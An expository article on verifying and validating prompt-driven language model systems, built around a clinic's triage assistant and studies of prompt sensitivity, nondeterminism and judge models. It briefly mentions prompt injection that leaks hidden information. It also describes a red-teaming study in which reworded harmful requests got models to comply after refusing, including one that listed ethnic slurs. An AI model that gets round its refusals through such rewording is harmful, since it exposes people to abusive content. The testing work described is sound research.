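# Verification and validation of language model systems whose behaviour depends on the prompt

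## Verification, validation and the parts of a prompt-driven system

Engineers verify and validate a system before they rely on it. Verification checks the system against its specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough for someone to check. Validation checks whether the system meets its users' needs in the setting where they will use it. Both aim at assurance, which is justified confidence that the system has a stated property, based on evidence that other people can examine. Both are harder for products built on large language models, because their behaviour depends on the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers.

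### From prompt to answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A token is a word or a piece of one. Lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025) divide writing an answer into two steps: computing these probabilities from all the text so far, then drawing one token at random according to them. The software appends that token to the text and repeats both steps until the answer is complete. A model that can predict text can therefore also write it, which is the basic intuition in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026).

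In more detail, the network gives each candidate token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the probability of drawing it is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the developer chooses. Suppose the answer so far runs "You should be seen" and only two tokens are in play, "now" with a score of 2 and "tomorrow" with a score of 1. At *T* = 1 their probabilities are 73% and 27%; at *T* = 0.5 they are 88% and 12%. Greedy decoding, the simplest strategy in Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues' *Text Models* (2024), always takes the most probable token, here "now". That removes the lottery but leaves the dependence on the prompt. A different wording of the request produces different scores, and a modest shift is enough to put "tomorrow" ahead.

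### What surrounds the model

Most people use a language model as part of an LLM-based system, a product that combines the model with instructions, data sources, tools, filters and ordinary code. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides such a system into three layers. The outer layer, the system shell, contains the interfaces, the code that runs tools, and safeguards such as retries and timeouts. The middle layer, orchestration, assembles the prompt. The innermost layer is the model with its sampling settings, which developers usually treat as a black box.

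A clinic's assistant, for example, might book appointments by phone and text message. A mother writes, "My son's lips are swelling up, can he see someone Thursday?" The shell checks her identity and runs her message through a filter. The orchestration code places the message after the system prompt (the clinic's standing instructions), along with the conversation so far and perhaps a page of opening hours from a document store. The model receives all of this as one text. Its output may be a reply or a line that the shell recognises as a request to look something up in the calendar. If it is a request, the orchestration code does the look-up, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. A last filter inspects the reply before it goes out.

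The mother wrote eleven words, but the full prompt may run to several thousand, most of them the clinic's own, so a change to the system prompt or the opening-hours page can alter the advice she gets. Ma and colleagues also point out that many faults arise between layers. For example, a formatting error in the shell can garble the prompt and cause the model to give a wrong answer, a fault that testing the model alone would not reveal.

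### Meeting the rules and meeting the need

In NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification proves that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation shows that it accomplishes its purpose in the intended environment with typical users. Course slides from UC Irvine summarize the two as "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" The slides also include software engineer Barry Boehm's 1984 definition of validation, which covered only compliance with the software requirements. NASA's broader definition is the useful one here.

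Suppose the clinic's specification requires the assistant to give the emergency number in its first sentence whenever a caller names one of thirty listed symptoms. Testers try every symptom in several phrasings, and the assistant complies each time, so verification succeeds. Then a frightened man phones about his father, who has gone grey and sweaty and "isn't making sense", and asks for the next free appointment. Nothing he mentions is on the list, so the assistant offers him Tuesday morning without giving the emergency number.

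Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found that language models identified relevant medical conditions far more often when tested alone than when people used them. They gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use either one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the models the full scenario text directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than the control group using their normal sources. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed.

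The gap was smaller for choosing the right level of care, which is closer to the clinic's concern. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them, and the difference was not statistically significant for one of the three models. The models date from 2024. Newer ones would probably score higher alone, but Bean and colleagues leave open whether people using them would do better. Either way, a test that gives the model a complete and orderly description leaves out the step in which a worried person decides what to type.

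### Two requirements of different kinds

The clinic sets two requirements for its assistant.

- **R1:** it must never disclose another patient's record.
- **R2:** it must recognise a described emergency and direct the person to emergency care.

A programmer can turn R1 into a rule about data access: in every session, every record that the code fetches belongs to the patient identified in that session. A reviewer can check this rule by reading the code that queries the database, without interpreting the assistant's sentences. If no other patient's record enters the prompt, and the training data contained none, the model has none to copy. Some details need care, but a specification can settle them. The calendar holds other people's bookings, so the look-up should return free times without names, and the mother needs an entry that authorises her to book for her son.

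The patient number in each query must also come from the login, never from text the model has produced. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (Zhou, 2026) lists several privacy risks of such features, including prompts that make a model ignore its instructions and leak hidden information. A filter in the query code also protects against these prompts, because no wording in a prompt can change the filter.

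Ordinary code can break R1 without the model being involved. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) reports that a bug in an open-source database library let ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories and may have exposed payment-related information of 1.2% of paying subscribers.

R2 is hard to treat this way. No database field marks a message as an emergency, and both halves of the requirement depend on meaning: what the person has described, and whether the reply really sends them to emergency care. A dispute from 2026 shows how important the second half is. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reported that the consumer tool ChatGPT Health advised too little urgency in more than half of the cases physicians judged to be emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation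 format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced the figure to four case descriptions, each in 16 variants. They objected to the test format because it made the tool choose a letter from A to D and did not let it ask questions.

They ran their own asthma case 25 times per format on five other models. Three of the models chose the letter for emergency care in 4, 6 and 0 of the 25 runs, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when they could answer in free text. On the original study's four emergencies, however, free text did worse: across six models, 50% of the answers were scored as not urgent enough, against 17% in the original format. All of those free-text failures advised being seen the same day, which the scoring ranked below "emergency department now".

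Someone with clinical knowledge has to decide whether "get seen today" satisfies R2, because testing cannot determine this. For a severe asthma attack, the clinic would presumably say it does not. The measured failure rate depends on that decision.

### Kinds of evidence

The standards bodies ISO and IEC have drafted a technical specification on the subject, numbered 42119-3 (2025), whose title begins *Artificial intelligence*. The draft describes formal methods, simulation and evaluation as complements to testing.

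Testing runs the system on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. For example, a tester sends the message about the swollen lips and looks at the reply. Formal methods use mathematics to prove or refute a property of a precise model of the system. A single proof about the query code can cover every patient number, but it doesn't cover anything left out of that model. Simulation replaces real users, tools or surroundings with artificial ones, such as a program that plays a panicking caller against a mock calendar. Evaluation is the loosest category and includes benchmarking, statistical analysis and measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The categories aren't cleanly separated (user acceptance testing falls under evaluation), and the draft's discussion of simulation is mostly about machines such as self-driving cars.

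Every test needs an oracle, the rule, program or person that decides whether an output meets the specification. If a function computes when a 20-minute appointment starting at 9.50 will end, the oracle checks that the output is 10.10. For the reply about the swollen lips, the oracle might be a nurse or a second language model acting as judge.

Soundness and completeness describe the checking method. By the ISO/IEC draft's definitions, a sound process never approves a property that the system lacks, and a complete one never fails to approve a property that the system has. A tool that checks the clinic's code for R1 might approve a program only if every database query has the patient filter written on the same line. This tool would be sound because every program it approves obeys the rule, but incomplete because it rejects a correct program that adds the filter in a separate function. A cruder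 tool might approve everything except programs containing one known faulty query. It would be complete because it passes every correct program, but unsound because it also passes programs with any other fault. Proving even basic properties of a large neural network is computationally hard, and ISO/IEC expect any method for that task to balance soundness and completeness.

### Where ordinary software assurance stops carrying over

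Much of ordinary practice still applies to prompt-driven systems, but the model is harder to test. Ma and colleagues find that unit, interface and load tests apply directly to the shell, which is conventional code.

Conventional testing assumes a specification that determines the correct result for each case. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) calls practices built on precise oracles and complete specifications often inadequate for language models. Part of the reason, according to Terragni's *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), is that one input can have many valid responses, and human labellers may not agree on which are correct. The clinic, for example, can write R2 in a sentence but cannot list every way people describe a stroke.

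Testers also cannot try every input. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different 20-word messages, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, the meaningful ones are still far too many to test. A tester can check a form field for age by trying values at the edges of its range, but the set of possible messages has no obvious edges. Huang and colleagues note that methods for generating test cases rely on an ordering between inputs, which is hard to define for texts. Small changes of wording can change the answer, so testers can only assume that a system that passes on one message will pass on a similar one.

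Random output makes even a single test less reliable. If the assistant misses a particular emergency in one run out of a hundred, a tester who sends that message ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. Greedy decoding only partly solves this, because identical prompts can still produce different responses under different runtime conditions, as *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* notes.

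The model may also change after testing. A clinic typically rents its model from a supplier, and suppliers update their models frequently, "sometimes without explicit versioning", according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026). After such an update, the clinic's test results are for a system it no longer runs, and Zhou warns that a regulated product's behaviour can change even though its own code has not.

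The survey by Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2024) was an early attempt to apply verification and validation to language models despite these difficulties. It first appeared in May 2023, and the journal version cites more than 370 works. They sorted the techniques into falsification and evaluation (finding failures and estimating how common they are), verification, runtime monitoring of a system in use, and regulation and ethical use. Because verification is resource-intensive, they would reserve it for models that have already passed the search for failures. They expected methods that work on a model's internal parameters to fail at the scale of language models, and urged research on black-box methods, which need only inputs and outputs.

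Many of the techniques they collected came from image classifiers and smaller language-processing models. They found that research on large language models had mostly exposed vulnerabilities, with little systematic work on verifying that a model was safe. They did describe a guarantee that allows for random output, which states that the failure rate is below a threshold *l* with probability greater than 1 − *ε*. For R2, the clinic might ask for fewer than one missed emergency per thousand messages (*l* = 0.001) at 95% confidence (*ε* = 0.05), but it would first have to specify which messages the rate covers.

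## How far behaviour changes with the prompt

Two people who describe the same emergency in different words can get different advice from the clinic's assistant, and so can one person who sends the same message twice. A tester who sees the advice change has to find out why. The model may have drawn different tokens at random, the server may have rounded its arithmetic differently, or the supplier may have replaced the model. The prompt may also have changed, through the user's wording, the clinic's instructions, a retrieved document or the earlier conversation.

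### The same prompt, a different answer

Answers can vary even under greedy decoding, because computers round the results of arithmetic. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. So the total depends on the order of addition, and a language model does an enormous number of additions for every token.

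*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of this variation to the way servers group requests. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's contents affect how the software splits up its sums. An identical batch can give an identical result every time, but users can't control who else is sending requests. According to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, this varying load is the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying answers. The company also published code that makes the sums independent of the batch. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that a different processor, driver or software library can also change the low-level arithmetic, and that library changes can affect results even with a fixed random seed.

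The numerical differences are tiny, so they matter mainly where two tokens are nearly tied. If "now" and "tomorrow" have almost equal scores, a change in the last digit can reverse their order, and the model then continues from the new word. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several processors, batch sizes and models and found significant variation for token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, but almost none near 0 or 1. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect on a whole test by repeating greedy decoding under 12 runtime configurations at each numerical precision and taking the standard deviation of the accuracy scores.

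Repeatable answers can still be wrong. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) gave a commercial model Japanese symptom descriptions and ten possible actions, from watchful waiting to calling an ambulance. Near-deterministic settings made the model's choices more reproducible, but in some dangerous cases it still recommended actions that were not urgent enough.

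Behaviour can also change when the supplier makes unannounced updates to the model's parameters, its filters or the supplier's own hidden instructions. A clinic can look for such updates by rerunning a fixed set of messages every week, but it first needs to know how much the answers vary in a week without an update.

### A different prompt, a different answer

Training encourages a model to give the same answer to "chest pain" and "my chest feels tight", but nothing in its calculation guarantees this. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Sadrieh (2026), reports that Aissi and colleagues found that models by default group prompts internally by shared vocabulary rather than by meaning.

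Standing instructions can change the advice a model gives. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* compared a default instruction with two based on how people reason in practice. Under the default, models recognised 13.4% of the cases that people could safely treat at home. The other two instructions raised this to 24.6% and 29.8%. Recognition of emergencies fell from 100% to 99% and 98%, but that change is too small to be sure of, especially with only two emergency cases in the test. A clinic that rewrites its system prompt to send fewer people to hospital should therefore test R2 again.

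Added data can have a similar effect. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), the study behind Mount Sinai's report, included a message from a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-support banner for all 16 versions of the message without laboratory results, but for none of the 16 with normal results, although the results had no bearing on the danger. In non-urgent cases, however, including measurements and test results cut the share of overcautious advice from 95.3% to 34.4%. Fetching a patient's recent results into the prompt might therefore make the clinic's assistant more accurate but also remove a safeguard.

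Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health's recommendation changed in 13.3% of borderline cases when the message included a remark that family or friends had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% without such a remark. They found no significant effect in clear-cut cases.

Earlier turns of a conversation have a cumulative effect, because the model processes them again each time it answers. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested eight models on questions about medical treatments. They asked each question in a positive form ("Does X work for Y?") and a negative one ("Does X not work for Y?"), and supplied identical summaries of clinical trials with both. A judge model then classified the direction of the evidence as described in each answer.

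When the user asked a single question, two answers to the same positively framed question agreed 75.4% of the time, while answers to a positively framed and a negatively framed question agreed 72.4% of the time. In scripted four-turn conversations, where the user cited a friend's experience and grew more convinced, these figures were 78.4% and 70.7%, so the effect of framing grew from 3 percentage points to nearly 8.

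### Measuring the change

Suppose the clinic tests R2 with one emergency in five wordings and sends each wording 20 times. The figures below are invented.

| Wording of the same emergency (invented) | Runs that direct the caller to emergency care |
|---|---|
| "I have had chest pain for an hour. It spreads to my left arm and I am sweating." | 20 of 20 |
| "chest pain 1 hr, left arm too, sweating" | 19 of 20 |
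| "For an hour now my chest has hurt, my left arm as well, and I'm sweating." | 18 of 20 |
| "Sweating, left arm hurts, chest hurts, been an hour. Any advice?" | 16 of 20 |
| "Could I book for this week? An hour of chest pain, left arm as well, and sweating." | 12 of 20 |

Let *p*ᵢ be the success rate for wording *i*. The mean is 85% and the worst wording scores 60%. The best-to-worst spread is max *p*ᵢ − min *p*ᵢ, here 40 percentage points.

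Sensitivity has several definitions. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, use the standard deviation of the success rate across wordings, which is 14 points in the example. (In medicine, the sensitivity of a test means something else, the share of real cases that it detects.)

Consistency is the share of pairs of answers that agree. If a tester picks two runs with different wordings, the chance that both succeed or both fail is *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ + (1 − *p*ᵢ)(1 − *p*ⱼ), which averages 73.5% over the ten pairs of wordings. The baseline is the agreement between two runs of the same wording, which is 77.4% in the table, so changing the wording lowers consistency by only about 4 points.

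The same data give a spread of 40 points and a consistency loss of 4 points. Yun and colleagues report a loss of about that size over all their questions, from 76.2% to 72.0%. The average loss can be small even when one wording does very badly, so wording may still matter a lot to some callers. The spread is also an imperfect measure, because it tends to grow as testers try more wordings, and with only 20 runs per wording, some of it is chance.

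### Studies of wording and format

Two studies published in 2024 made the problem widely known, and Sadrieh's thesis summarises both. Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found that accuracy differed by up to 76 points between equivalent formats. Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased the instructions and ran more than 6.5 million evaluations over 20 models and 39 tasks. Paraphrasing changed both the models' scores and their ranking. The 76-point gap is the largest found, so it doesn't indicate how much results vary for a typical user.

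In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered established benchmarks with typos, stray characters, added context and paraphrases. They averaged results over six multiple-choice tests and compared the worst alteration of each kind with the original. Typos and other word-level changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrases lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7 points. The largest drop, about 21 points, came from padding the prompts given to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with characters such as quotation marks and line breaks.

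Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in correctness between questions that a model consistently gets right or wrong and questions where its correctness changes with the form of the prompt. The second part was about half of the total for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so this part includes any run-to-run variation and is an upper bound on the effect of the prompt.

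Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the latter with its reasoning switched off. They set 100 short tasks that required an exact word count, changed only the sentence stating the count, and collected three answers per wording. Across eleven models, "Answer using exactly N words" succeeded 49.5% of the time. "Avoid using any number of words other than N" succeeded 28.9% of the time, although "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" reached 46.9%. The first wording scored 49.2% when repeated in a second experiment, so run-to-run variation cannot explain the 20-point gap between the first two wordings.

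In a follow-up with nine models, moving the number to the end of a positive sentence lowered success from 54.9% to 36.7%, so negative phrasing isn't the whole explanation either. The wording also changed the models' ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 came first under the plain instruction and fifth under "Use no word count except N". The experiment shows that strong models of 2026 can respond very differently to sentences with the same meaning, although counting words has little in common with recognising a heart attack.

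Other behaviour is steadier when the prompt is reworded. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) posed dilemmas between a living being and an object, such as a dog in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolour, both out in the rain. Across 262 paraphrased dilemmas, four models showed no statistically reliable change in how often they put the living being first.

### How much of it comes from the scoring

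*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) includes an example of two different ways to fail. The prompt describes an elderly smoker with a cough and asks for the diagnosis in a set format with named fields. When the vocabulary was changed, the model still gave the right diagnosis, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but renamed the fields, so a strict program would reject the answer. When the sentence structure was changed, the model chose pulmonary oedema, which is wrong under any scoring. The models tested, among them GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are old, but the distinction between a format error and a wrong diagnosis matters for every study of this kind.

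Hua and colleagues argue that most of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. Many benchmarks score a model by the probabilities it assigns to the listed answers, rather than by what it writes. These probabilities can shift when the labels change from "A:" to "(1)". Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model compared the written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a point. A careful rule-based checker for mathematics did about as well as the judge, which suggests that the problem is crude rules rather than rule-based scoring in general.

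*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar artefact. The researchers trained one small model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so both training sets contained the same facts. On a science test, the English model was 5.3 points ahead under probability scoring, but the models scored 33.1% and 33.2% when they wrote out their answers.

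Given these results, the largest historical gaps are poor evidence of what a clinic's callers would experience. But the wording of a prompt can still change individual answers. In a human check by Hua and colleagues, annotators marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, and for 52% on a set of very hard science questions. So for roughly a quarter of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, even though the averages barely moved. Sadrieh likewise attributes 54% of the variability on individual examples to the interaction between phrasing and example, which means that a phrasing that helps with one question can hurt with another.

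In some experiments, a scoring artefact is unlikely to explain the results. Zhan and colleagues' checker only counts words, although it includes any heading or opening remark that the model adds. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote clinical cases to change the patient's gender or tone, then asked models and a control group of physicians the same yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient needed a visit. Because some rewrites might have changed the medical facts, they also separately analysed the cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. In those cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0. These models are also old, and GPT-4o generated the rewrites, but a scoring artefact would not easily explain why the models lost accuracy when the physicians did not.

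Some apparent sensitivity to the prompt may be a correct response to a changed message. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had an independent physician check 60 patient-style rewrites of triage cases, and they replaced the eight that the physician found had altered the urgency or content. The answer format still mattered with the corrected set. On the four emergencies, models advised too little urgency in 21% of answers when they had to reply to the patient's message with a letter, compared with 50% when they replied in free text. Each format produces a new answer, so the experiment cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

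For the clinic, both effects are worth measuring. It can have a nurse read a sample of the answers that change with the wording and record whether the advice itself differs. A judge model could read more of them, but it is also sensitive to wording.

### Whether newer training reduces it

Greater size alone has not reliably made models less sensitive to the prompt. Sadrieh cites results for the Llama 2 chat models in which the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 with 7 billion parameters to 0.156 with 70 billion. Claude Opus 4.5's small loss under paraphrase is encouraging, but its loss from typos is close to that of much weaker open models. Romanou and colleagues found that written-out reasoning helped the model only a little in a test of the most harmful word-level changes, cutting its average loss from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

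Developers can also train for robustness by showing the model many phrasings of each task. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) compared several ways to do this on four models with up to 8 billion parameters, then tested the models on kinds of task absent from the training. The simplest method, which uses one phrasing per training batch, raised the smallest Llama model's score on its worst phrasing from 0.21 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. More elaborate methods, which penalise the model for treating equivalent prompts differently, mostly did no better. Their improvements on the training tasks did not carry over to new ones.

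Every method left a gap of 40–57% of performance between the best and worst phrasing. Sadrieh and Štefánik found one likely obstacle, which is that training on a batch of mixed phrasings pulls 57–64% of the model's parameters in conflicting directions. Sadrieh's thesis proposes a way to resolve these conflicts during training. It nearly halved the variation on individual examples in fully retrained models, with little loss of accuracy. Neither study included a model of the size a clinic would rent.

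## Requirements, test cases and the judging of answers

To test R2, the clinic's requirement about emergencies, someone has to decide what to look for in a reply, which messages to send, and how to tell a pass from a failure.

### From a sentence to a test

A tester can see only what a model writes, not whether it has "recognised" anything. A testable version of R2 therefore states that if the message describes an emergency, the reply must include an instruction to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department now. Before anyone counts failures, the clinic has to decide whether borderline phrases such as "get seen today" meet this requirement.

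A test message exercises R2 only if it describes an emergency. "What are the signs of a stroke?" is about emergencies, but the person asking may be revising for an exam, so the clinic would learn almost nothing about R2 from a hundred such questions. The clinic also needs non-emergency messages in the test, because an assistant that sends everyone to hospital would pass every emergency case.

The oracle, which decides whether a reply passes, is the hardest choice. A program that searches replies for the word "ambulance" would pass "You don't need an ambulance" and fail "Go to the emergency department now". A nurse would judge both correctly but has no time to read thousands of replies, which is why many testers use a judge model.

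The oracle must also fit the claim being tested. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante et al., 2026) discusses a developer's statement that its models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts. Prompts can test this statement, but a tester would be wrong to count every compliant answer as a failure, because the developer said that compliance would sometimes occur.

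### Comparing answers with each other

Metamorphic testing avoids some of the difficulty of defining a correct answer. The tester changes a prompt in a known way and checks whether the answers to the two prompts satisfy a rule, called a metamorphic relation.

Some relations require the answer to stay the same. If the tester rewords "I've had chest pain for an hour" as "My chest has been hurting for an hour", the advice should be equally urgent. Other relations require the answer to change, or forbid it from changing in the wrong direction. If a father asks for an appointment about his daughter's rash, and the tester adds "and she's struggling to breathe", the advice must not become less urgent. The tester can check this without knowing how urgent the rash was. According to Moshood and colleagues, Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations of this kind from earlier research on language processing.

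An assistant that offers Tuesday morning in reply to both chest-pain messages satisfies the relation but violates R2. The method can also record a false failure if a rewording accidentally changes how urgent the message is.

### Testing what developers claim

The share of requirements, or of cases within a requirement, tested by at least one prompt is a better measure of coverage than the number of prompts. The number of prompts is a poor measure because a thousand rewordings of one message about a heart attack all test the same symptom and leave strokes untested.

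Moshood and colleagues measured coverage in this way with a method called LEST. They used the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the developers' published reports on each model's abilities and risks. Software extracted 178 statements from the cards about mental health and self-harm, violent and other harmful content, and bias. Three researchers then decided which statements were claims about the model, which of those claims prompts could test, and which prompts tested them. The prompts were 97 requests from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark of requests that a model should refuse.

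| Claims in the two system cards | Number |
|---|---|
| Safety claims identified | 56 |
| Testable by prompting | 29 |
| Testable by prompting and exercised by at least one of the 97 requests | 17 |
| Testable by checking whether the model refuses | 11 |
| Testable by refusal and exercised by at least one request | 9 |
| Contradicted by at least one confirmed failure | 6 |

Most of the 27 untestable claims concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that an outsider can't repeat. Another 12 claims were testable but had no matching request, even though the benchmark requests came from the same three subject areas as the claims, so a shared topic doesn't ensure that a benchmark tests a claim. More rewordings would not have helped, because they would all have come from the same 97 requests. With a looser filter for near-duplicates, the researchers could have kept 11,081 reworded prompts, about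 six times as many as they did.

The rewording was a metamorphic test, because a model that refused the original request should also refuse a version with the same harmful intent. LEST made seven kinds of edit, including synonyms, paraphrases, added adjectives and the replacement of one social group with another. Automatic checks removed versions that were ungrammatical or too far from the original in meaning, which left 1,836 versions. Each model refused more than 95% of the original requests. Three judge models then voted on every reply and flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original but appeared to comply with a reworded version.

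When the three researchers read the flagged cases, they confirmed only 19. In 159 cases the edit had removed the harmful intent, so there was nothing to refuse. In another 18 they couldn't agree whether the intent remained. Of the replies in the other 135 cases, 94 did not comply with the request, and 22 were unclear or the researchers disagreed about them.

Faulty tests were much more common among the flagged prompts than among the prompts as a whole. In a separate sample of 150 reworded prompts, 89% had kept their harmful intent, compared with 28% of the flagged ones. This would be expected even if the model worked well, because a good model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so a prompt that lost its harmful intent in rewording is especially likely to be flagged. A tester therefore can't assume that the reported failures are real just because most prompts in a random sample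 are sound.

The two models gave 3,417 replies to reworded versions of requests they had originally refused. Automatic checks flagged 9.1% of these replies as failures, and 19 replies (0.6%) were confirmed as failures. Those 19 contradicted six of the nine claims, because a single counterexample can contradict a general claim.

How much a contradiction matters depends on how one reads the claim. After describing Claude Opus 4.8's results on a bias benchmark, Anthropic's card for the model said that it "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". The model refused a request for slurs against Black people, but when a reworded prompt asked about slurs against Asian Americans, it listed some and suggested that the list might help with education or content moderation. It did the same in four repeat runs. These answers contradict the card's sentence if it is read as a general promise, but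 arguably not if it only describes the benchmark results.

The researchers read only flagged replies, so nobody knows how many failures the judge models missed. They also agreed only moderately on which claims a refusal test could contradict. The three claims without a counterexample remain unverified, since other prompts might still produce one. The models ran without a system prompt, so a product with its own instructions and filters could behave differently.

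### False alarms and the true failure rate

A fairly accurate judge model can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose the clinic's assistant mishandles 1% of emergency messages, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both good and bad replies. Among 10,000 replies there are 100 failures, and the judge flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 good replies, which is 495. Of the 590 flags, 95 are correct, or 16%. The flag rate is 5.9%, almost six times the true failure rate.

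The clinic can correct for this if it knows the judge's error rates. Let *h* be the share of real failures that the judge flags, *f* the share of good replies that it flags by mistake, and *p* the true failure rate. The share of all replies that it flags is then

*q* = *hp* + *f*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

In the example, *p* = (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.01, the correct 1%.

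Estimating *h* and *f* requires a nurse to grade some of the same replies as the judge. Small samples don't help much when failures are rare. If the judge flagged 10 of 200 replies that the nurse considers good, the best estimate of *f* is 5%, but true values from about 2% to 8% are plausible. With *f* at 2%, the corrected failure rate is 4.2%. With *f* at 8%, it is negative, which is impossible and means only that the data are consistent with no failures. The clinic therefore couldn't tell a nearly perfect assistant from one that misses one emergency in 24.

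Reading all the flagged replies is often a better use of the nurse's time. She would read 590 replies and confirm 95 failures, so the failure rate in this batch would be at least 0.95%. The five missed failures would be among the 9,410 unflagged replies. A random sample of 500 of those replies would probably contain none of the five, but it would show whether the judge was missing many failures. LEST's confirmed rate of 0.6% is also a lower bound, but without the check on unflagged replies.

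### How steady a judge model is

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, yet a judge model is itself sensitive to its prompt. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models instructions for grading conversations, answers and summaries, with five wordings of each instruction. In one wording, the models had to judge whether a response was "understandable", and in another whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". Human annotators rated the wordings as describing much the same task.

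The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*),

where *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance. If two judges each pass 90% of replies at random, they will agree 82% of the time. An observed agreement of 91% therefore gives a kappa of only 0.5. The correction matters for a clinic whose assistant is usually right, because two careless judges who pass almost everything will nearly always agree.

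When the models graded the same material repeatedly with identical instructions, kappa was 0.89. When the wording changed, it fell to an average of 0.40 in the breakdown by model and task, though Subasic and colleagues give 0.24 in their discussion. Both figures are far below the 0.80 reached by ten people who worked from the various wordings.

The models' verdicts were more consistent when the questions were concrete. Kappa was 0.69 when they checked whether a supplied text supported an answer, but 0.26 when they judged the overall quality of a conversation. For R2, it is probably better to ask a judge whether the reply tells the person to seek emergency care now than whether the reply is safe.

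Most of the models in the experiment are no longer current. A side comparison included the newer GPT-5.1, but its main result was how often GPT-5.1's scores matched GPT-4o's, which doesn't directly measure GPT-5.1's sensitivity to wording.

Raising the temperature from almost zero to 0.7 also cut kappa, from 0.89 to 0.39, even though the instructions were identical. Combining the verdicts from several wordings made the judges more consistent. A selective version of this method achieved 86% of the improvement with about twice the computation of a single wording, whereas using all five wordings every time takes five times as much. But several wordings can agree on the wrong verdict, so the clinic would still need the nurse's grades.

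### Detailed rules or general values

A specification can spell out every step of a conversation or state only what the system should achieve. Detailed steps are easier to check. In *FASTRIC*, Jin (2025) wrote prompts as finite state machines, which list the stages of a conversation and the inputs that move it from one stage to the next. For example, a conversation to book a medical appointment might go from "ask the reason" to either "offer times" or "direct to emergency care". A tester can compare a transcript with the list, turn by turn.

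Jin described a maths tutor for young children at four levels of detail and ran a scripted 21-turn conversation 20 times per level with each of three models. The score was the share of turns completed before the first violation. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.67 with the least detailed description and 1.00 with the other three. ChatGPT-5's score rose from 0.46 to 0.90 over the first three levels, then fell to 0.39 at the most detailed level.

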